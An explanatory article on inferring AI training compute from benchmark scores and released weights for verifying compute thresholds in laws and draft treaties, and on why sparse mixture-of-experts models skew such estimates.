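# Mixture-of-experts models and the inference of training compute from capability

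## What are verifiers trying to infer, and what is a mixture-of-experts model?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that chips use for fractions. The counts are so large that researchers usually write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

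A mixture-of-experts model, also called a sparse model, is a language model that leaves most of its parameters unused on each token. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words that the model reads. The unused parameters require no operations. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. Anyone estimating a model's training compute from the outside needs to know whether it is dense or sparse, because a sparse model can reach the same quality with several times fewer operations.

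### Limits written in FLOP

Laws and draft treaties on AI often impose duties based on training compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have used the same threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists these thresholds alongside those in treaty proposals, which range from 10^21 FLOP (Miotti and Wasil) through 10^23 (Bilge) and 10^24 (Trager and colleagues) to 10^25 (the campaign group PauseAI). *Taking control* (2023) also includes a moratorium threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

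A detailed example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. It contains the full text of a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need inspectors' approval and be monitored, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Further training of existing models could not exceed 10^23 FLOP. No state has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will is missing.

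Under the draft's counting rule, a training run includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on large text collections. The count is the higher of the number of operations in the format used and the equivalent number in 16-bit format, so a developer who trains in the less precise 8-bit format still has to count every operation in full.

Scher and colleagues chose the lines partly based on what small groups could do. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would need roughly a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. A hobbyist would not cross the lower line by accident, and an undeclared group with sixteen chips would find it impractical to reach the upper one. The upper line is also somewhat below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company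 DeepSeek trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they settle for limiting its training compute as a proxy. Nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training, while a developer can count operations in advance. An investigator who has only the finished model must do the reverse and infer compute from capability. This requires a stable relationship between the two, but the relationship changes as algorithms improve. By the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the number of operations needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year.

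### Evidence about a training run

Most plans for verification do not depend on such inference. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that firmware on AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory, so that inspectors can later match the snapshots to a declared run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, described how a developer could hand over a training transcript, with data, code and intermediate versions of the model, and how an auditor could test whether it is genuine. If it is genuine, the auditor can calculate the run's compute directly from it. Some of the tests add as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features on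 the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors for quantities such as power draw, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies.

All of this takes access, equipment or informants. If a state stays outside the agreement, or a company releases a model whose training nobody declared, the finished model may be the only evidence. The usual method is to compare its scores on standard tests with those of models whose compute is known.

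Inference from released models belongs with the methods that Baker and colleagues call supplementary mechanisms, such as satellite images and open-source information. It doesn't need the developer's consent, but it cannot settle a case alone. It misses every model that stays private, and a developer who recognises the tests can distort the results. It is most useful for pointing inspectors to a declaration that deserves a closer look.

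Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, reach a similar view of all methods that a state can use without the other side's cooperation. These methods show broadly what another state is doing, such as how much it invests in chips and power, but give no reliable detail about individual computations. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, also sort their ten methods partly by how much access each requires.

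### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

Modern language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Inside the model, each token is represented by a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. A layer processes the vector in two stages. Attention first brings in information from other tokens in the text. The feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights to make it longer, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by another matrix to restore its original length.

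The feed-forward layer holds most of the weights. The experiments in *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple, 2025) use a design in which a full-sized feed-forward layer has three matrices with a combined 12d² weights, where d is the width, and attention has 4d². At a width of 4,096, that is about 200 million weights against 67 million. Designers chose to make the feed-forward part sparse because it accounts for three quarters of a layer's weights and most of its operations.

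A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many parallel ones, the experts. Each expert has its own weights. A small extra component, the router, determines which of them process a given token:

1. The router multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix that has one row for each expert. The result is one score per expert.
2. The layer keeps the K experts with the highest scores, where the designer has fixed K in advance, and skips the rest. This is the top-K choice.
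3. A function, commonly the softmax, turns the K remaining scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. Each chosen expert computes its own output from x.
5. The layer adds up these outputs, each multiplied by its weight.

With g_i for the weight of expert i and f_i(x) for its output, the result is

y = Σ g_i · f_i(x), summed over the K chosen experts.

Suppose a layer has four experts and K is 2. For one token, the router gives experts 1 to 4 the scores 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0. Experts 1 and 3 have the highest scores, and the softmax turns 2.0 and 1.0 into weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. The layer's output is 0.73 times the output of expert 1 plus 0.27 times the output of expert 3. Experts 2 and 4 perform no operations for this token, though the next token may well go to them.

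The router's matrix is part of the model's weights, and training adjusts it together with the experts. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts. The model's quality depends partly on how finely the designer divides the layer and how evenly the router spreads tokens over the experts.

### Total parameters, active parameters and the activation ratio

Take a layer with 64 experts of 10 million parameters each, of which every token uses 2. The layer stores 640 million parameters and uses 20 million on a token. (The router adds little. At a width of 2,000 it would have 128,000 weights.)

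A model's total parameters are all the weights it stores, including those of every expert. Its active parameters are the weights that process one token. The activation ratio is the share of a layer's experts that one token uses, here 2 out of 64, or about 3%. Some designs include shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's scores and count as used. If the toy layer also had one shared expert of the same size, the ratio would be 3 out of 65, or 4.6%. Abnar and colleagues use sparsity, which is 1 minus the activation ratio.

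The activation ratio applies only to a layer's experts, because attention and the other ordinary parts of the model run on every token. A model with 30 of the toy layers and another billion parameters outside the experts would store 20.2 billion parameters and use 1.6 billion on each token. That is about 8% of the total, even though only 3% of the experts are active. Multiplying the total by the activation ratio would give about 0.6 billion, which understates the active parameters by more than half.

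### From active parameters to training compute

Training compute follows from the active parameters by a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The 6 comes from counting the operations on one weight when the model trains on one token. In the forward pass, which computes the model's prediction, the model multiplies the weight by one number and adds the product to a sum, which takes 2 FLOP. The backward pass works out how each weight contributed to the error, using two calculations of about the same size as the forward pass. One carries the error signal back through the weights to the layer below, and the other computes the correction for each weight. Together they take another 4 FLOP, for a total of 6. An expert that the router skips takes part in neither pass for that token, so the formula doesn't count its parameters.

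The rule leaves some operations out. Attention also compares tokens with one another, which takes an amount of compute that depends on the length of the text instead of the number of weights. The router uses somewhat more than 6 FLOP per weight, and Abnar and colleagues allow 14. They counted the operations of each component separately and compared the total with the simple rule's estimate. The ratio of the two counts stayed close to one at every level of sparsity they tried, and it moved closer to one as models grew.

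Their formula also shows why the rule is good enough for large models. With a width of 4,096, texts of 2,048 tokens and one full-sized expert active, the attention comparisons add about 6% to what the rule gives for the layer. At a width of 1,024 they would add 25%. With 64 experts at the larger width, the router accounts for about 0.2%. For large models, the main uncertainty is therefore in the rule's inputs.

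DeepSeek-V3 is a convenient real model for checking the calculation. DeepSeek reports that the model has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones, and that the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times 37 billion times 14.8 trillion is 3.3 × 10^24, in line with the figure that Scher and colleagues quote. Using total parameters instead of active ones gives 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high. That would put the model well above the European Union's threshold of 10^25, although its initial training stayed below it.

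### The problem for an outside investigator

A sparse model can look as if its developer used far more compute to train it than they did. If the weights are public, an investigator can avoid this error by counting active parameters. But the weights don't show how many tokens the model was trained on, and the error is harder to avoid if the investigator relies on test scores instead. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) cites a case from Tian and colleagues (2025) in which a sparse model called Ling-mini-beta, with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, matched a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters with less than a seventh of the compute. An investigator who knew only dense models would infer the larger amount of compute from the scores. A factor of seven is nearly two years of algorithmic progress at the pace Scher and colleagues assume,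 and it can make a permitted run look like a violation. A developer who used 2 × 10^23 FLOP, well inside the monitored range of the MIRI draft, would seem to have used 1.4 × 10^24 and broken the ban.

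## How is training compute read off from benchmark scores, and what error does sparsity cause?

Epoch AI is a research institute that keeps a database of notable AI models. Its public document *Estimation* explains how staff fill in figures that developers do not publish. Where they can, they count operations from a model's architecture and training data. Otherwise they multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the utilisation, which is the share of that speed used for operations the model requires. When information for both methods is scarce, they use benchmark scores. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks, usually scored from 0% to 100%.

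### From a score to a number of operations

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models with known training compute on many benchmarks. Epoch's examples include the models Llama 3, Mistral Large and Nemotron-4, and the benchmarks MMLU (exam questions from dozens of subjects), GPQA (difficult science questions) and BigCodeBench (programming tasks).
2. For each benchmark, fit a curve that gives the score as a function of training compute. Epoch uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts flat, rises and flattens again near the top.
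3. Take a model of unknown compute and read each curve backwards, from the score to the compute that would normally produce it. The result is the imputed compute.
4. Cross-validate the result by leaving out some of the scores and checking that the estimates remain reasonable.
5. Combine the result with whatever else is known about the developer's computing resources.

One way to write the curve in step 2 is

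score = σ(a · (log10 C − m)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the training compute, m is the power of ten at which a model scores 50%, and a sets the steepness. Reading the curve backwards means solving for C:

log10 C = m + (1/a) · ln(score / (1 − score)).

Suppose m is 25 and a is 1. A model that scores 60% then has an imputed compute of 10^25.4, or 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A score of 61% would raise the estimate by 10%, but near the top of the curve, going from 95% to 96% raises it by about 70%. An investigator should therefore use several benchmarks, preferably ones on which the unknown model scores near the middle of the range.

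For sparse models in the collection, Epoch counts only the active experts, so the models' known compute is the number of operations actually performed. The database records fine-tuning separately from the main training compute. The MIRI draft treaty counts fine-tuning as well, so an investigator can't compare a compute figure imputed from benchmark scores with the treaty's thresholds without allowing for fine-tuning.

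Epoch suggests that it may help to fit the curves only to models of similar algorithmic efficiency, which get about as much capability out of each operation. When Epoch estimated the training compute of leading models from 2024, it kept only those about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or better. This removes outdated models, but the fit can still mix dense and sparse ones, because the Llama 3 models are dense and a more efficient sparse model also passes the filter.

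Epoch also warns against using imputed figures to study how benchmarks relate to compute, since the figures already assume such a relationship. This circularity would be especially harmful for sparse models. If an investigator imputed a sparse model's compute from a dense baseline and then added the model to that baseline, the model would fall exactly on the dense curve and seem to confirm the curve.

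### One scale for many benchmarks

An alternative to a separate curve for each benchmark is to combine the scores into one number for capability first. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a method from educational testing, which can compare students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)).

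Each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. In Epoch's worked example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, the expected scores are 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI therefore distinguishes more clearly between models near its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range of capabilities.

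The fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. It uses 59 benchmarks and yields an index value for 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Before fitting, Epoch rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as zero and, where a benchmark is known to contain faulty questions, the best achievable score counts as one. For each benchmark, it takes a model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort. The index's units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

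In November 2026 Epoch changed how it fits the index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) set out the earlier method, which chose the single set of values that minimised the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. Its error bars showed how far one model's capability could move before the fit became 5% worse. The new method is Bayesian and produces a probability distribution for every capability, difficulty and slope. It also estimates separately how noisy each benchmark is. Epoch reports the mean of each model's capability distribution and a 90% interval around it. A model now also needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores outside that range give little information about capability.

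Epoch AI's *Publications* lists the report on the change, by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry, and says the change gives better-justified uncertainty and allows direct comparison between models. Epoch AI was already publishing intervals, and a table from September 2026 gave OpenAI's o1 a value of 142.7 with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7. The formula for the expected score is unchanged. In practice, the change gives anyone inferring compute a sounder estimate of how much of the uncertainty comes from the test scores.

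The index contains no information about compute, so an investigator needs a second fit to get from capability to FLOP. Ho and colleagues used a straight line:

capability = k · ln C + b.

Here k is the gain in capability when compute is multiplied by e (about 2.7), and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. A model with a higher b needs less compute to reach the same capability. k was estimated within three families of Llama models, because models in a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average was 0.168, on a capability scale where GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, but the estimates for the three families ranged from 0.12 to 0.20.

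With that k, they found that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year, compared with the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues assume. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall each year. At the central rate, a baseline a year out of date would overestimate a new model's compute by a factor of six even if every model were dense.

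A single number for capability also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their index value predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. The choice of benchmarks therefore affects the imputed compute. Epoch AI also notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, tune more aggressively to benchmarks. If so, these models' scores overstate their capability, and the imputed compute is too high.

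### The size and direction of the error

The straight line makes it easy to see what sparsity does. Let EL be the efficiency leverage, the compute a dense model needs for a given quality divided by the compute a sparse model needs. A sparse model trained with compute C then performs like a dense model trained with EL × C:

- dense model: capability = k · ln C + b
- sparse model: capability = k · ln(EL × C) + b

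An investigator with a baseline of dense models knows k and b and solves the first equation for the compute. For a sparse model this gives

imputed compute = e^((capability − b)/k) = EL × C.

Training compute is overestimated by a factor of exactly the efficiency leverage (EL), and k and b cancel out. The same holds for each separate benchmark curve, where sparsity shifts the model by log10 EL along the compute axis, whatever the curve's shape.

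Measured values of the leverage depend on the model's design. The Ling-mini-beta comparison gave a leverage of roughly 7. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, this equals 0.168 × ln 7, or 0.33 units of capability, about a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The conversion to the current index is rough, because the two fits use different data. If the 0.84 units that Ho and colleagues found between the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to the 20 points between them on the index, a leverage of 7 corresponds to about 8 points. The September interval for o1 was less than 3 points wide, or about a factor of two in compute, so the uncertainty from test scores can be much smaller than the error from sparsity.

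Adding more benchmarks reduces the noise from any one test but doesn't remove the error, because every curve is off in the same direction. Cross-validation can't reveal the problem either if all the models in the baseline are dense. The held-out scores fit well, and the estimates for the unknown model agree on a figure that is seven times too high. The Bayesian interval doesn't cover the error because it describes how well the scores determine capability and doesn't involve compute.

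Sparsity and an outdated baseline cause errors in the same direction, but simply multiplying the two errors would be wrong because some of the sixfold yearly gain may come from developers switching to sparse designs. Ho and colleagues do not separate that part from the gains due to better data or training methods.

A baseline built only from sparse models causes the opposite error. A dense model trained with compute C performs like a sparse model trained with C/EL, so the baseline gives an estimate of C/EL. With a leverage of 7, a dense run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the MIRI draft's limit, would look like a run of 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is below the limit, so a sparse baseline can hide a violation by a developer who trains a dense model.

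### A baseline with both kinds of model

Many public collections include both dense and sparse models. Suppose half the models in the baseline are sparse and the leverage is again 7. If the two kinds cover the same range of compute, the fitted line runs halfway between the dense line and the sparse one on a logarithmic scale, so it differs from each by a factor of the square root of 7, or about 2.6. The baseline therefore overestimates the training compute of each sparse model by a factor of about 2.6 and underestimates that of each dense model by the same factor.

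If a share p of the baseline models are sparse, the baseline overestimates a sparse model's training compute by a factor of EL^(1−p) and underestimates a dense model's by a factor of EL^p. With a quarter of the models sparse and a leverage (EL) of 7, these factors are 4.3 for sparse models and 1.6 for dense ones. The error is larger for whichever kind is rarer in the baseline.

Mixing sparse and dense models also makes the baseline look noisier. In the half-and-half case, sparse models lie 0.42 to one side of the line in log10 of compute and dense models 0.42 to the other, since log10 7 is 0.845. If this spread is independent of the models' existing spread, the two combine by adding their squares, so a standard deviation of 0.3 would rise to √(0.3² + 0.42²), or about 0.52. An investigator would then allow a wider margin for normal variation, and a false declaration would have to be further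 from the truth to produce a compute anomaly, a gap too large for that margin to explain.

These figures assume that the dense and sparse curves are parallel, so that the leverage is the same at every scale, and that both kinds of model cover the same range of compute. If the leverage grows with compute, so does the error. For the second assumption, suppose the dense models in the baseline cluster tightly around 10^24 FLOP and the sparse ones around 10^25. The line fitted through both clusters is too steep, because the difference in scores between them includes the gain from sparsity as well as the gain from extra compute. The imputed compute would be correct for a typical model of either kind, but for a sparse model trained with 10^26 FLOP it would be 3.5 × 10^25, too low by a factor of nearly three. When the ranges differ, even the direction of the error depends on how a model's compute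 compares with that of others of its kind.

The parallel curves also suggest two remedies, either fitting separate baselines for dense and sparse models or using a single baseline and correcting for leverage. Both require knowing whether the unknown model is sparse, and the correction also requires an estimate of its leverage.

### How much a factor of seven matters

Epoch AI grades the figures in its database by confidence, and each grade stands for a 90% interval. *Confident* means within a factor of 3, *Likely* within a factor of 10 and *Speculative* within a factor of 31. A figure that follows from published details without assumptions is Confident. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is Speculative because it rests on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training.

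A sevenfold error is more than twice the margin for a Confident figure but within the margin for a Likely one. The pooled error of 2.6 times would fit within even the narrowest grade's margin if it were the only uncertainty, but it never is. The table therefore adds the half-and-half spread of 0.42 to each grade's own error, treating both as normally distributed.

| Grade | Interval | Interval with the pooled spread added |
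|---|---|---|
| Confident | ±3 times | about ±7 times |
| Likely | ±10 times | about ±17 times |
| Speculative | ±31 times | about ±44 times |

Knowing whether a model is sparse therefore matters most when the other evidence about its training compute is good, and changes little when the estimate is already uncertain by a factor of 31.

In early 2025, Epoch AI compared models' training compute with their accuracy on GPQA Diamond, the hardest version of the GPQA questions. Most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that level, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. A factor of 7 is 0.845 of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so it corresponds to about 10 points. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, accuracy rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase, or about 14 points for a factor of 7, but the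 scores followed the trend much less closely.

Ten points is a large difference on this test. In Epoch's table, most GPQA Diamond scores have a standard deviation of 2 to 4 points. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 3-point difference in score changes the imputed compute by a factor of about 1.8.

Some models in the table show the error. DeepSeek-V2, a sparse model trained with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, scored 42%. So did Nvidia's dense Nemotron-4 340B, which took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. An investigator who matched the two would overestimate DeepSeek-V2's compute by a factor of 18. The dense Llama 3.1-70B is a better comparison, since it scored 45% with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Adjusting for the 3-point gap at Epoch's average rate gives an estimate of about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, which is 4.4 times too high. The two dense models were released within about six weeks of each other, yet they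 give estimates that differ fourfold. This is why Epoch advises using comparison models of similar efficiency.

Sparse models do not always score above the dense trend. DBRX, a sparse model from Databricks, was trained with 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 30%. The dense Llama 3-8B reached the same score with 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so estimating DBRX's compute from Llama's would underestimate it by a factor of 3.6. Google's dense Gemma 2 27B beat DBRX by 5 points with slightly less compute.

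Comparing models from one developer doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity either. DeepSeek's earlier dense model, with 67 billion parameters, scored 21% after 8.0 × 10^23 FLOP of training. Four months later, DeepSeek-V2 scored twice as high with only slightly more compute. At Epoch's average rate, a gain of 20 points would take nearly 50 times the compute, far more than the leverage in the Ling-mini-beta case. Better data and fine-tuning probably account for much of the difference, and the average rate is unreliable for a score below the 25% that guessing would give. The efficiency leverage predicts the error only when the baseline models match the unknown one in everything except sparsity. Public benchmark tables rarely include such a match, so researchers have to train dense and sparse models under the same conditions to measure the leverage.

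## What do released weights reveal about training compute, and what do they leave out?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, an investigator can work out one factor in the model's training compute, the FLOP per token, without using test scores. The weights and the configuration file released with them determine this figure almost exactly, but they don't record how many tokens the developer used in training.

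### FLOP per token from the configuration file

A configuration file lists the settings that a program needs to run a model. Zhang and Su (2025) give the main ones for DeepSeek-V3 in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models*. The model has 61 layers and a width of 7,168. Its first three layers have ordinary feed-forward networks with an inner width of 18,432. Each of the other 58 layers has one shared expert and 256 others, from which a router picks 8 for each token. All of these experts have an inner width of 2,048.

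Each expert consists of three 7,168 by 2,048 matrices, with 44 million weights in total. The 257 experts in a layer have 11.3 billion weights, and the nine that each token uses have 396 million. Attention adds another 187 million weights per layer.

The same calculation works for Llama 3.1 405B, the dense model that Meta describes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It has 126 layers, a width of 16,384 and feed-forward networks with an inner dimension of 53,248. The table gives the results in billions of weights.

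| Part of the model | DeepSeek-V3, stored | DeepSeek-V3, used on a token | Llama 3.1 405B, stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers and experts | 657.7 | 24.2 | 329.8 |
| Attention | 11.4 | 11.4 | 71.9 |
| Routers | 0.1 | 0.1 | none |
| Input table | 0.9 | looked up | 2.1 |
| Output matrix | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Total | 671.0 | 36.6 | 405.8 |

These totals match the developers' published figures. The input table holds one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The model looks up a row without doing any arithmetic, so Epoch AI counts the lookup as zero FLOP.

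The number of experts per token is the one setting that the matrix shapes do not show. The stored weights would look the same whether the router picked 4 experts or 16, so the investigator has to trust the configuration file or test how well the model runs with other values. DeepSeek-V3 allows a cross-check. Its nine experts per token, each with an inner length of 2,048, add up to 18,432, which is also the inner length of the three ordinary layers. Every layer therefore does the same amount of feed-forward computation.

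### Text length and discarded parts

The attention comparisons that the simple rule leaves out are not small for DeepSeek-V3. In Epoch AI's formula for an attention layer, they take

2 × heads × text length × (key size + value size)

operations per token in the forward pass. Heads are parallel copies of the attention calculation, and keys and values are the vectors that they compare and combine. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads with a key size of 192 and a value size of 128, and it trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens. Over 61 layers that makes 2.0 × 10^10 FLOP, on top of 7.3 × 10^10 for the weights, an addition of 28%. Half of it disappears if the count skips comparisons with later tokens, which the model ignores. For Llama 3.1 405B, with texts of 8,192 tokens, the same formula adds only 8%. Sparsity shrinks the feed-forward work but not the attention work, and DeepSeek's heads are large for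 the model's width.

The configuration file gives the longest text a model accepts, which can be far longer than the texts it trained on. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek extended the limit to 128,000 tokens after the main run, in two phases of 1,000 steps each. Those phases covered about 126 billion tokens, less than 1% of all training tokens. By Epoch AI's formula they used about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4% of the main run's compute, which is consistent with the 4.5% they added to its chip time. An investigator who assumed full-length texts throughout training would estimate about ten times as much compute as the simple rule gives.

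This may have happened in a table in *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), a paper on training families of language models. The table lists 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP for Qwen2.5-14B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba. By the simple rule, the model's 14 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens give only 1.5 × 10^24. Adding the compute for attention over texts of 131,072 tokens, given the model's width of 5,120 and its 48 layers, would bring the total to 8.5 × 10^24.

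For shorter texts the choice of method matters much less. *Scaling with Collapse* gives 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3 8B. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, applies the simple rule to a Llama model with the same number of parameters and training tokens and gets 7.2 × 10^23. A baseline that combines several published tables should have all its entries recomputed with one method. A 1.3-fold difference is harmless by itself, but it may affect dense and sparse models unequally.

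Developers can also train parts that aren't needed to run the model. DeepSeek-V3 was trained to predict the next two tokens, using an extra module that users can discard when they run it. If that module is about as large as one layer and uses the output matrix a second time, it adds 4% to the training FLOP per token. Published weights without the module would not show this extra compute.

### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B compared

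Both developers published their token counts, so for these two models from 2024 the calculation can run to the end.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| FLOP, from active parameters | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| FLOP, from total parameters | 6.0 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
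| Tokens per active parameter | 400 | 39 |
| Tokens per total parameter | 22 | 39 |

Meta reports 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, which matches the rule's estimate. Counting total parameters instead of active ones would make DeepSeek-V3's training run look 1.6 times as large as Llama's, when Llama 3.1 405B took 11.5 times as much compute.

Nearly all of that 11.5-fold difference comes from the active parameters, which anyone can count from the published files. The token counts differ by only 5%, so an investigator who knew neither of them but assumed they were similar would still have estimated a ratio of 11.

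DeepSeek tested DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B in its own framework, before fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.1% on MMLU against 84.4% for Llama, and 61.6% against 49.0% on the MATH problems. On plain text prediction they were almost level, at 0.548 and 0.542 bits per byte, where lower is better. From these scores, an investigator who used Llama as the dense comparison would have estimated that DeepSeek-V3 took at least 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about eleven times the compute it actually used. That ratio isn't a clean measure of efficiency leverage, since the two companies used different data and DeepSeek had raised the share of mathematics and code in its own.

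### The missing token count

Models of the same size can differ enormously in how much text they trained on. *UberWeb* lists four dense models with 3 billion parameters, and their token counts are 1, 9, 11 and 15 trillion. For models with 8 billion parameters the range is wider still:

| Model with 8 billion parameters | Training tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| DatologyAI 8B | 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^22 |
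| Llama 8B | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |

Under the MIRI draft treaty, the first two runs would need inspectors' approval and the last would be illegal. An inspector could not tell from the models' sizes which run was the illegal one.

Developers have a practical reason to train small models on far more text than the cheapest route to the same quality would require. Training costs more, but small models are cheap to run. Meta says it trained its smaller Llama models "for much longer than is compute-optimal" for this reason. Alibaba trained the 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameter versions of Qwen3 on the same 36 trillion tokens, which works out to 4,500 tokens per parameter for the largest of the three and 21,000 for the smallest.

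If the developer of a sparse model has not published a token count, an investigator who guesses it from a ratio of tokens per parameter also has to choose which parameters to count. For example, the model might have 1 trillion total parameters but only 50 billion active ones.

- With Llama 3.1 405B's 39 tokens per active parameter, it saw 1.9 trillion tokens and took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP.
- With DeepSeek-V3's 400 tokens per active parameter, it saw 20 trillion tokens and took 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP.
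- With DeepSeek-V3's 22 tokens per total parameter, the figures are 22 trillion and 6.6 × 10^24.
- With Qwen3's flat 36 trillion tokens, it took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the European Union's threshold.

The estimates span a factor of nearly 20, even though the FLOP per token is known exactly. Dividing by active parameters and using a dense model's ratio gives by far the lowest result. For a sparse model, a ratio from another sparse model of similar design is better.

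### What an efficient developer would have chosen

An investigator can also ask how many tokens a developer would have used to get the best model for a given amount of compute. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, worked this out for dense and sparse models on the same data. They are the Ling team at Ant Group, which trained the Ling-mini-beta model. For each compute budget, they trained models of several sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allowed, and noted which combination had the lowest loss, the error in predicting text. Their fitted laws for the best number of tokens D at a compute budget C are

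- dense: D = 15.26 × C^0.4578
- sparse: D = 5.22 × C^0.4905

At 10^22 FLOP, the dense law gives 1.8 × 10^11 tokens and the sparse law 3.2 × 10^11. The best sparse model for that budget is trained on 1.8 times as much text as the best dense one, with correspondingly less compute per token. Tian and colleagues attribute this to sparse models' greater capacity, which lets them absorb more data at the same FLOP per token.

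The laws come from runs of 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, so 10^22 is more than 30 times the largest run. They describe a single sparse design, with 4 of 64 experts plus one shared expert active, an activation ratio of 7.8%. The unit is also ambiguous, because the main text defines FLOP per token as one forward pass, while the appendix counts training as three times a forward pass. If C leaves out the backward pass, both token counts at a true 10^22 FLOP fall by about 40%, though the gap between the dense and sparse models hardly changes.

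An investigator who has the weights knows the FLOP per token but not the training budget, so the scaling laws have to be used in reverse. Dividing the compute budget C by the number of training tokens D gives the best FLOP per token for each budget, and the investigator can then find the budget that matches the model. DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model, needs about 2.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. The sparse law pairs that with 2.1 trillion training tokens and the dense law with 0.6 trillion, but DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion. The sparse law's estimate is too low by a factor of seven, and the dense law's is lower still by a factor of nearly four.

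Part of that shortfall comes from extrapolating over three orders of magnitude, and part comes from companies training on well over the compute-optimal number of tokens. Tian and colleagues treated this as common practice and imitated it, training each of their later test models on more than three times the optimal number.

Meta fitted its own law for dense models, D = 0.29 × C^0.53, from runs of up to 10^22 FLOP. At 10^22 it gives 1.3 × 10^11 tokens, not far from the Ling team's dense figure. Meta says the law gives 16.55 trillion tokens at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, close to what the company used. The published coefficients actually give 10.5 trillion, and reaching 16.55 trillion would require an exponent of 0.538. Raising the exponent by less than 0.01 therefore increases the result by more than half, so such laws give only rough estimates at large scale.

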